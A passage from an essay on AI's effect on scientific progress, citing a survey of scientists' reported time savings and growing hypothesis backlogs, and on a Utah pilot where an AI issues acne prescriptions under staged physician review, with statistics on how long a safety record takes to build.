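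Scientists in other fields report saving time but not always getting further. For *AI in Science*, a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, Codreanu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week. In a 45-hour week, that would let them do about 18% more if every task could use the spare time equally well. But 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. The study concludes that the bottleneck is moving to later stages, such as testing and checking.

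These are the scientists' own estimates, and people are not very good at judging how much time a tool saves them. The backlog is also hard to interpret, because a laboratory with a hundred untested ideas instead of ten is no slower than before, and may be better off if AI helps it pick the best ones, as MacAskill and Moorhouse expect. The survey shows that ideas are arriving faster than laboratories can test them, but not whether the tested ideas have improved, which would be the first sign of intelligence making up for the shortage of experiments.

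A pilot in Utah shows how an institution might give an AI authority over people outside the company that built it. Becker's Hospital Review reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026) that since 5 October an AI from Nolla Health has been allowed to issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. It can prescribe only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews the decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample. Utah had already let another company's AI renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines.

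The AI gains freedom by treating patients without serious mistakes, so it does not have to persuade anyone or show that it is brilliant. A cleverer model would also have to treat 500 patients, though in this case the wait may be short if enough people with acne sign up.

For more dangerous decisions, building up a record takes much longer. If an AI treats 500 patients without a serious error, one can be fairly confident that its true error rate is below about 0.6% (3 divided by 500). That may be good enough for prescribing acne cream. Showing with the same confidence that fatal errors happen less than once in 100,000 cases would take about 300,000 patients. If the harm took five years to appear, the regulator would also have to wait five years. A record would not have helped with a decision like Roosevelt's in 1941, because nobody had made a similar decision before.
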